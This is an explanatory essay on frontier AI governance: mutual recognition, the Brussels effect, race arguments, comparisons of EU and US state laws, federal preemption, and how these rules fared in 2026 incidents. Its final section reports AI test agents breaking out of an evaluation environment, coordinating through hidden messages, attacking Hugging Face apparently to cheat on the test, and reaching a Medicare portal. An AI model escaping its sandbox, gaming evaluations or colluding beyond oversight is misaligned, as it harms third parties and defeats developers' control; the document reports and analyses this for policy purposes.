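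Mutual recognition, a popular remedy under which countries accept each other's safety certificates, could make the problem worse. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, calls for it. It would save companies from repeating the same tests, and it would most help small companies, which can't afford lawyers in dozens of countries. But if five certifiers each have an independent 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, a developer that can try them all has a 67% chance of getting it certified. Marwala would limit recognition to systems that meet strong common standards, but countries would also need to share refusals so that a developer couldn't hide a failed test.

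### How strict rules can spread

Large markets can instead lead other places to adopt stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and manufacturers accepted them because they wanted to sell cars there. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule also have a reason to want it elsewhere, because rivals that haven't paid would lose their advantage. German carmakers that exported to the United States, for instance, supported tighter limits in Europe.

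The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide even though no law requires it. She argues this happens when the market is too big to abandon, the regulator is able and willing to set strict rules, customers can't move away, and making one product costs less than making several. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU law is a simple example.

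*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both for parts of the AI Act, then a draft. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely among large American companies with systems the Act calls "high-risk".

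The AI Act's influence outside Europe has been modest so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use terms from the EU's 2016 data protection law in their privacy policies worldwide, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act. This is weak evidence, because a privacy policy would not necessarily mention an AI safety law, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only a few months. Stronger evidence comes from Lancieri and colleagues, who report that Apple and Meta cited legal uncertainty when they held back some of their latest AI models in Europe. A company that holds back a model only in Europe leaves its product unchanged elsewhere, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues considered such an effect unlikely for AI in the short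 to medium term.

The effect should also vary between kinds of AI rules. Training a frontier model twice is very expensive, so a rule about training is likely to shape the one model that a company sells everywhere. Switching off a feature or adding a notice for European users only is much cheaper, so rules about features will tend to change products only in Europe.

Other governments have shown some interest in copying the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes its growing influence in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and critics' worries that poorer countries can't enforce a law designed for Europe. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that export to the EU will lobby for the same rules at home, much as the German carmakers did. However, a resemblance between two laws doesn't prove that one government copied the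 other.

A rule that spreads through the market can also spread a mistake, as Basel did. No treaty body reviews the rule, and the countries that end up with it did not vote on it. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that the design of the EU's rules matters globally if they are likely to spread. When companies follow those rules worldwide, it shows only that making one product is cheaper than making two, so it isn't evidence that the rules are good.

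### Do stricter countries lose the AI race?

Politicians often argue that a country with strict AI rules will fall behind its rivals. In 2025 the US senator Ted Cruz said that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that this argument depends on three doubtful assumptions: that speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers considerably, and that the lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

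On the first assumption, Abiri cites a popular public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Private investment in AI was almost twelve times as high in the United States as in China in 2024. Ideas, leaked models and researchers all cross borders, so followers catch up cheaply. But the ranking figures cover only about a year, and the gap could widen again. The ranking also measured which answers users preferred, which is weak evidence of an ability such as hacking.

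The best counterargument is that even a short lead could be decisive if AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, because the leader would then pull further ahead each month. Abiri's figures don't rule this out, since they date from before AI did much of that work.

Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. China's binding rules do restrain its companies, but in his example regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, which is a serious delay if leads last only months. He also reports that companies that completed a British trial scheme for financial products raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But regulators chose which companies to admit, so some of them would probably have done well anyway, and another study he cites found a gain of only 15%. His evidence on American medicines is more useful. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6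 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and reformed the process. A well-staffed regulator can therefore be much faster than an understaffed one, although review is only the last stage of years of testing. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be costly, and mentions estimates that the American banking law of 2010 cost banks over $50 billion a year.

The third assumption matters most. If a rival can steal or reproduce a dangerous model within months, a country that skipped safety tests to build it first has helped to arm the rival. This is a strong argument for guarding models, and security rules slow research less than limits on what a company may build. But fast copying also weakens the case for acting alone, because a country that refuses to build a dangerous model gains little protection if another country builds it six months later. Abiri's argument supports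 rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do, and it points towards an agreement with those rivals on the remaining risks.

### One international institution or several?

An agreement needs a body to run it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, climate and arms treaties to compare a single international body for AI with several separate ones.

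A central body can stop policies from contradicting each other. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to use HFCs, gases that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments took nearly 30 years to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries and small campaign groups that can't send people to every meeting.

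But central bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Central bodies also face a choice between including more countries and setting stronger obligations. Negotiators kept most of the Paris climate agreement free of legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. A central body that does its job badly can also block better attempts, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

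They add that a patchwork fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This is the 0.00032 calculated above, and the argument has the same two limits. First, the parts are not independent, because the same few powerful governments sit in most of them and can stall them all. Second, a weakest-link harm can occur without the whole patchwork failing. If one body covers military AI, another covers trade and none covers stolen models, the first two can work perfectly and still not prevent harm from a stolen model.

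Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether existing bodies filled such gaps before trying to replace them. They also discussed a way to avoid choosing between a broad agreement and a deep one, in which the countries that matter most for one problem make a narrow agreement and others join later. This approach seems to suit the security of frontier models, because the United States and China produce most of them. An agreement between the two would be hard to reach, but it would cover more of the danger than a treaty signed by 150 other countries without them.

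## How much do frontier AI rules differ, and should national law override state law?

No treaty sets common safety rules for frontier AI, so the largest developers follow the laws of several countries and American states at once. These were the main rules in December 2026. (The "operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training a model.)

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
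|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction and security | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
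| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, report at release, summaries of risks from internal use, whistleblower protection | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same plan, reports and summaries, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
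| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same as New York, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models from 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria; separate duties for generative and "high-impact" AI | Risk assessment and reduction, with results sent to a ministry | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | January 2026 |
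| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public, whatever their size | Security assessment and filing before launch, content controls, labels | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Fines and suspension under other laws | August 2023, with later additions |
| United Kingdom | Companies that agree | Access for government testers | None | None | Since 2023 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | AI businesses in general | Cooperation with government policy | None | None | September 2025 |
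| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None reported | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The arrangements in the last three rows depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models because developers let it. Japan's government can investigate a company and advise it, but cannot fine it for ignoring the advice. President Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as the Associated Press and other outlets reported.

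### Do the rules share a common core?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. The compromise used much of California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that "largely tracks" the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois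 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

All three states require large developers to publish a safety plan, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. Under the final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must explain in its plan how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The plan must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around human oversight.

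The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. New York can penalise it for publishing no plan, for misleading people about the plan, or for breaking it. A developer that wrote a lax plan covering every topic, and kept to it, would probably break none of these rules.

The EU's duties go further. A provider of one of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework much like the American plans, but they send it to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only if that would help manage the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that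 doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

South Korea also requires risk assessments from developers of the largest models, though its maximum fine is too small to matter to them. China's regulators instead review services before the public can use them, and much of the review concerns political content. The EU and three American states therefore share the common core of plans and incident reports, and South Korea has part of it.

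This similarity limits how much governments can learn from one another. New York and Illinois copied California before anyone knew how well its law worked. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and both will combine and anonymise the reports. The states chose a text that a governor had already signed and the industry had largely accepted. That is a reasonable way to pass a law, but it provides little evidence of whether the law makes anyone safer.

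### Conflicts, duplicate paperwork and gaps

Two rules truly conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, gave an example at a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. The complaint is fair, although a company may be able to check someone's age and then delete the evidence, and it concerns children's use of online services rather than the development of frontier models.

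Countries can disagree more sharply about the answers a model may give. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while a 2025 US order requires federal agencies to buy only politically neutral models. Meeting both requirements with one model would be hard, but a company can offer a different version in each market.

True conflicts among the frontier safety laws are hard to find, because a developer can usually meet the strictest requirement everywhere. For example, a developer that discovers a reportable incident at noon on 1 March must report it by noon on 4 March in New York and Illinois, and by 16 March in California. A report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard", which is true of the deadline but exaggerates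 the practical difference.

Duplicate paperwork is a more realistic complaint. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points out that large developers will have to file overlapping reports with several states from January 2027. Each of the three states normally expects a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. That makes twelve filings a year with much the same content. New York and Illinois also require registration, and New York charges developers for the cost of running its new office.

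The costs are probably small for companies of this size. If each summary cost $50,000 to prepare (an invented and fairly generous figure), the eight filings a year beyond the four owed to the first state would cost $400,000. Every company that must file them has revenue above $500 million, so this is less than 0.1% of its revenue.

New York's law already includes a way to reduce the duplication. The state's regulator may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and developers then only have to send New York copies of their federal reports. Illinois goes further by requiring its agency to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reports, catastrophic risk and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law has no similar provision for reports filed with other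 states, but the three regulators could still agree on a common form.

Gaps between the laws matter more than duplication, because a serious event may go unreported. New York's law counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and California's uses the same wording. A developer whose dangerous model was stolen would therefore not have to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt. For this weakest-link risk, a report would be most useful before then. The EU code requires one within five days, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

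Other differences depend on the size of the company and how it uses the model. *New York RAISE Act*, a National Law Review guide, explains that all developers of frontier models must report incidents to the state. But the law's section on fines mentions only large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could apparently fail to report without being fined. Europe's extra duties begin at a tenth of the American computing threshold and apply regardless of revenue. But the EU's Act mainly covers models placed on the European market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research may have no duties under the Act for that model, while the three states require summaries of the risks.

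The penalties differ most. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, but New York could seek no more than $1 million for a first violation. New York can also fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share of costs. A company that cared only about money might pay that and carry on. State fines will probably influence large developers mainly through publicity, since a lawsuit over a broken safety plan would worry customers and investors.

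Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer follows its safety plan. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law, which is different from judging the quality of the safety plan. Schruers objects that lawmakers have yet to define what an AI audit should measure. California legislators have been considering related questions in AB 1405, on AI auditors, and SB 813, on private verification bodies.

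### What do the differences cost?

Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of how much the differences between frontier AI laws cost. The best-known American figure comes from the tech trade group CCIA, whose chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

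About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow businesses down, which he assumed rather than measured. It also covers every kind of state AI law, while only three states have so far passed the safety-plan laws compared here. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. Companies spend some money lobbying on bills that fail, but they never have to comply with them.

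The European Commission estimated in 2021 that its planned rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this figure applied the costs to all spending on AI, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15% of systems to count as high-risk. Both estimates covered the whole cost of complying with one law, most of which a company would bear even if every country had the same law.

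The closest estimate of what differing state laws cost is for privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent of the Center for Data Innovation, calculated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses over $1 trillion in ten years. The foundation assumed that every state would pass one. Privacy laws also apply to millions of businesses, while the frontier AI laws apply to perhaps a dozen developers.

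Delayed launches are easier to observe, because companies announce the dates. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU in July. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. These delays were a loss for people who wanted the products.

The AI Act was probably not the main cause, though. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all three products had arrived. Ireland's data protection regulator had questioned Google and Meta about their use of personal data, and Apple blamed an EU competition law. The delays are good evidence that a region's rules can keep AI products out for a while, but weak evidence about the burden of frontier safety rules. A fair test would compare launch dates since August 2025 and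 separate the AI Act's effect from that of the older laws.

### What the EU postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as software used to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law known as the digital omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The National Law Review reported that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

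The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and European standards bodies were supposed to spell out what that means. They ran late, so companies would have had to guess what compliance required. Several governments also hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In 2025, dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was under pressure to make Europe's economy more competitive. It estimated that its package of digital reforms, which included the AI changes, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

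The delay was defensible, since a duty that nobody can interpret adds legal costs and does little for safety. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection from biased software, and companies that prepared on time gained nothing from doing so. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once the standards were complete, or on a final date if they never were. The European Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could leave the EU with the same problem if the standards are late again.

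The omnibus also shows how hard it is to correct a large statute. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the EU barely finished in time, even though most of the institutions involved agreed that some delay was needed.

### How Washington tried to override the states

In the United States, the dispute is over whether Congress or the states should write the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, which included no federal AI safety law to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and legislators of both parties objected that it would also strike down protections for children and artists. An attempt to attach a similar ban to a defence bill later that year also failed.

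President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of their federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because federal law overrides state law only where Congress has passed a statute or given an agency the power to make rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, including a July 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

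By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the administration's theory, but the administration's opposition had probably affected two states. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a much weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, though the law also had many opponents in Colorado and the legislature had already postponed it once. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's law, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The threats did not stop New York and Illinois, larger states with Democratic governors, from passing their final laws.

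Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In addition, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

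The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower. It would require large developers to assess risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

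Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Trahan then published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

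### The case for one national rule

The case for a national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model and sells it in all 50 states, and a biological attack or cyberattack would not stop at a state border. Californians have no obvious right to choose the safety rules for a company in Texas with customers in Florida. Yet SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it may apply well beyond the state. Unlike a state emergency office, the federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can judge whether a model would help somebody build a bomb.

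Comparing states is also a poor way to test this kind of rule, because the same few companies will have to follow all three laws for the same models. Once the Illinois audits begin, researchers may learn something by checking whether auditors find problems that a company's reports to California left out. But a federal agency could run the same test by auditing some developers before others.

Even defenders of state power accept much of this. Fiefia said in the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a similar division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division suits deepfakes and hiring software because their harm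 is mostly local.

### The case for state laws

The practical argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a replacement. Most preemption attempts since 2025 would have restricted the states immediately and left federal safety rules for later or never. A three-year freeze would cover several generations of models, a period Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI." Congress has weakened protection this way before, when its mild warning on cigarette packets displaced stronger state proposals.

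State laws also offer some protection against a federal regulator that is understaffed, mistaken or too friendly with the industry. Three attorneys general can each sue a developer that breaks its safety plan, and a company would find it harder to persuade all three not to sue than to persuade one agency. This protection is limited because the three laws share a text and all rely on what developers report about themselves, so if that approach fails, it will fail in all three states. But having several enforcers still guards against lax enforcement, even if the rules themselves are badly designed.

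State legislatures can also correct mistakes faster than Congress usually does. New York rewrote its law within months of passing it. A federal statute that barred states from adding their own rules could leave a poor rule in place for decades, as happened with supersonic flight.

### A federal floor

Trahan's revised bill would set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. If Congress required incident reports within five days, for example, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, while New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would remain. People in the 47 states that lack such protection today would gain it, and nobody would lose protection they already have.

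It can be hard to decide which rule is more protective. New York's deadline is shorter than the five days the EU code allows for a stolen model, but New York does not count the theft until somebody is injured. If Congress adopted the EU's version, a court would have to decide whether New York's rule was stricter, weaker or both. It would help to compare the rules one duty at a time and have a named agency make the decision. The New York and Illinois provisions on equivalent federal rules already work roughly like this.

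Industry would also get less from a floor than from full preemption, since states could keep adding duties. Schruers wants a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a strong enough federal law would provide that in practice, because states would have little reason to go beyond it. He is probably right about incident reports and safety plans, where the three states already mostly agree, but he may be wrong about audits, because nobody yet knows what works and states will want to try different methods.

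On present evidence, a national floor looks better than a ceiling for frontier developers' duties. State rules probably add little cost for companies of this size, though nobody has measured it, while the loss from a weak national ceiling could be large and slow to correct. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if states passed laws that truly conflicted, or if Congress enacted duties at least as strict as the states' and gave an agency the staff to enforce them. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal rules were in force, which would avoid the gap that the 2025 moratorium would have created.

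Any such law will probably need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and more in both houses if the president vetoes it. Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. At the December debate, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

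## How did the first frontier AI rules fare in the incidents of 2026?

The rules already in force had their first serious test in mid-2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers. In June, one agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. In July, hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Neither incident physically harmed anyone. By then the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year and California's SB 53 for six months. But the European Commission could not enforce the EU duties until 2 August, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027.

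### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had relaxed their usual refusals and put them in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get online during an evaluation on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

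METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

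Many newspapers wrote that the models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The distinction could matter in court, because a developer might argue that a law about "loss of control" does not cover a model that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means.

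Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian intrusion took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

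After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of its past training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after discovering it, OpenAI told the Australian government by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

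OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government took nine more days to tell its own AI specialists. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. The agency that ran the portal had rated the impact as low, and its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public in late September.

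### Did the law require a report?

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Time from OpenAI's discovery to telling those affected | A day at most | At least 29 days |
| Report due under the EU Act? | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Probably not |
| Report due under SB 53? | Arguable | Probably not |
| Report filed with the EU? | Yes, on an undisclosed date | None has come to light |
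| Report filed with California? | Not public | Not public |

In the EU, reporting worked at least partly for the Hugging Face attack. On 31 July Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also reported the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But outsiders cannot check whether that report was on time. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. (ABC Color links the report to a different incident, on a German website. Euractiv says OpenAI never reported that one, so the spokesman was probably referring to Hugging Face.)

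Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act required a report. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

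The Commission's reading is sensible, because there is little reason to exempt laboratory work once the model is on somebody else's servers. OpenAI also said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so the exemption for unreleased models may not have covered the whole attack. But the Commission's reading would probably not apply to the Medicare intrusion, where an unreleased model entered a computer in Australia.

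The Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Other researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had looked for security flaws there. According to Euractiv, OpenAI filed no report on either incident and may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

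California's definition is even narrower. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' secret coordination in July might qualify as the fourth kind. If so, OpenAI, which identified its agents on 20 July, had until 4 August to report it. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first summary, in 2027, will be anonymised, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report.

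OpenAI itself seems to think California's rules have a gap. In August it asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents like this one, which helps explain how the news could arrive in a general inbox. Its government is reviewing whether the intrusion broke other Australian laws.

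### How the authorities responded

On 29 August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, and if the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

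The European Commission then called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One question was whether developers test their models in environments the models cannot break out of. By mid-October the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

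These powers go beyond voluntary cooperation because the Commission can keep asking after a company thinks it has said enough. But the Commission sent the requests almost seven weeks after the attack, and most of its work so far has been finding out what happened. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not said whether it sent OpenAI and Anthropic simple requests or formal decisions, which are stricter.

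American authorities relied on older and more general laws. On 30 September, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack did not prompt the investigation but may have changed what the FTC asks about.

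California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the complaint alleges OpenAI made misleading statements to the public. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

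Bonta chose these claims even though California has a law written for frontier AI, SB 53. That law would let him penalise a developer that broke its own safety plan, but only by up to $1 million per violation. A nuisance claim can lead to a court order to fix the danger, and it does not require a "critical safety incident". General law has filled part of the gap left by SB 53, but only after the incident, and no court has yet decided whether the claims are sound.

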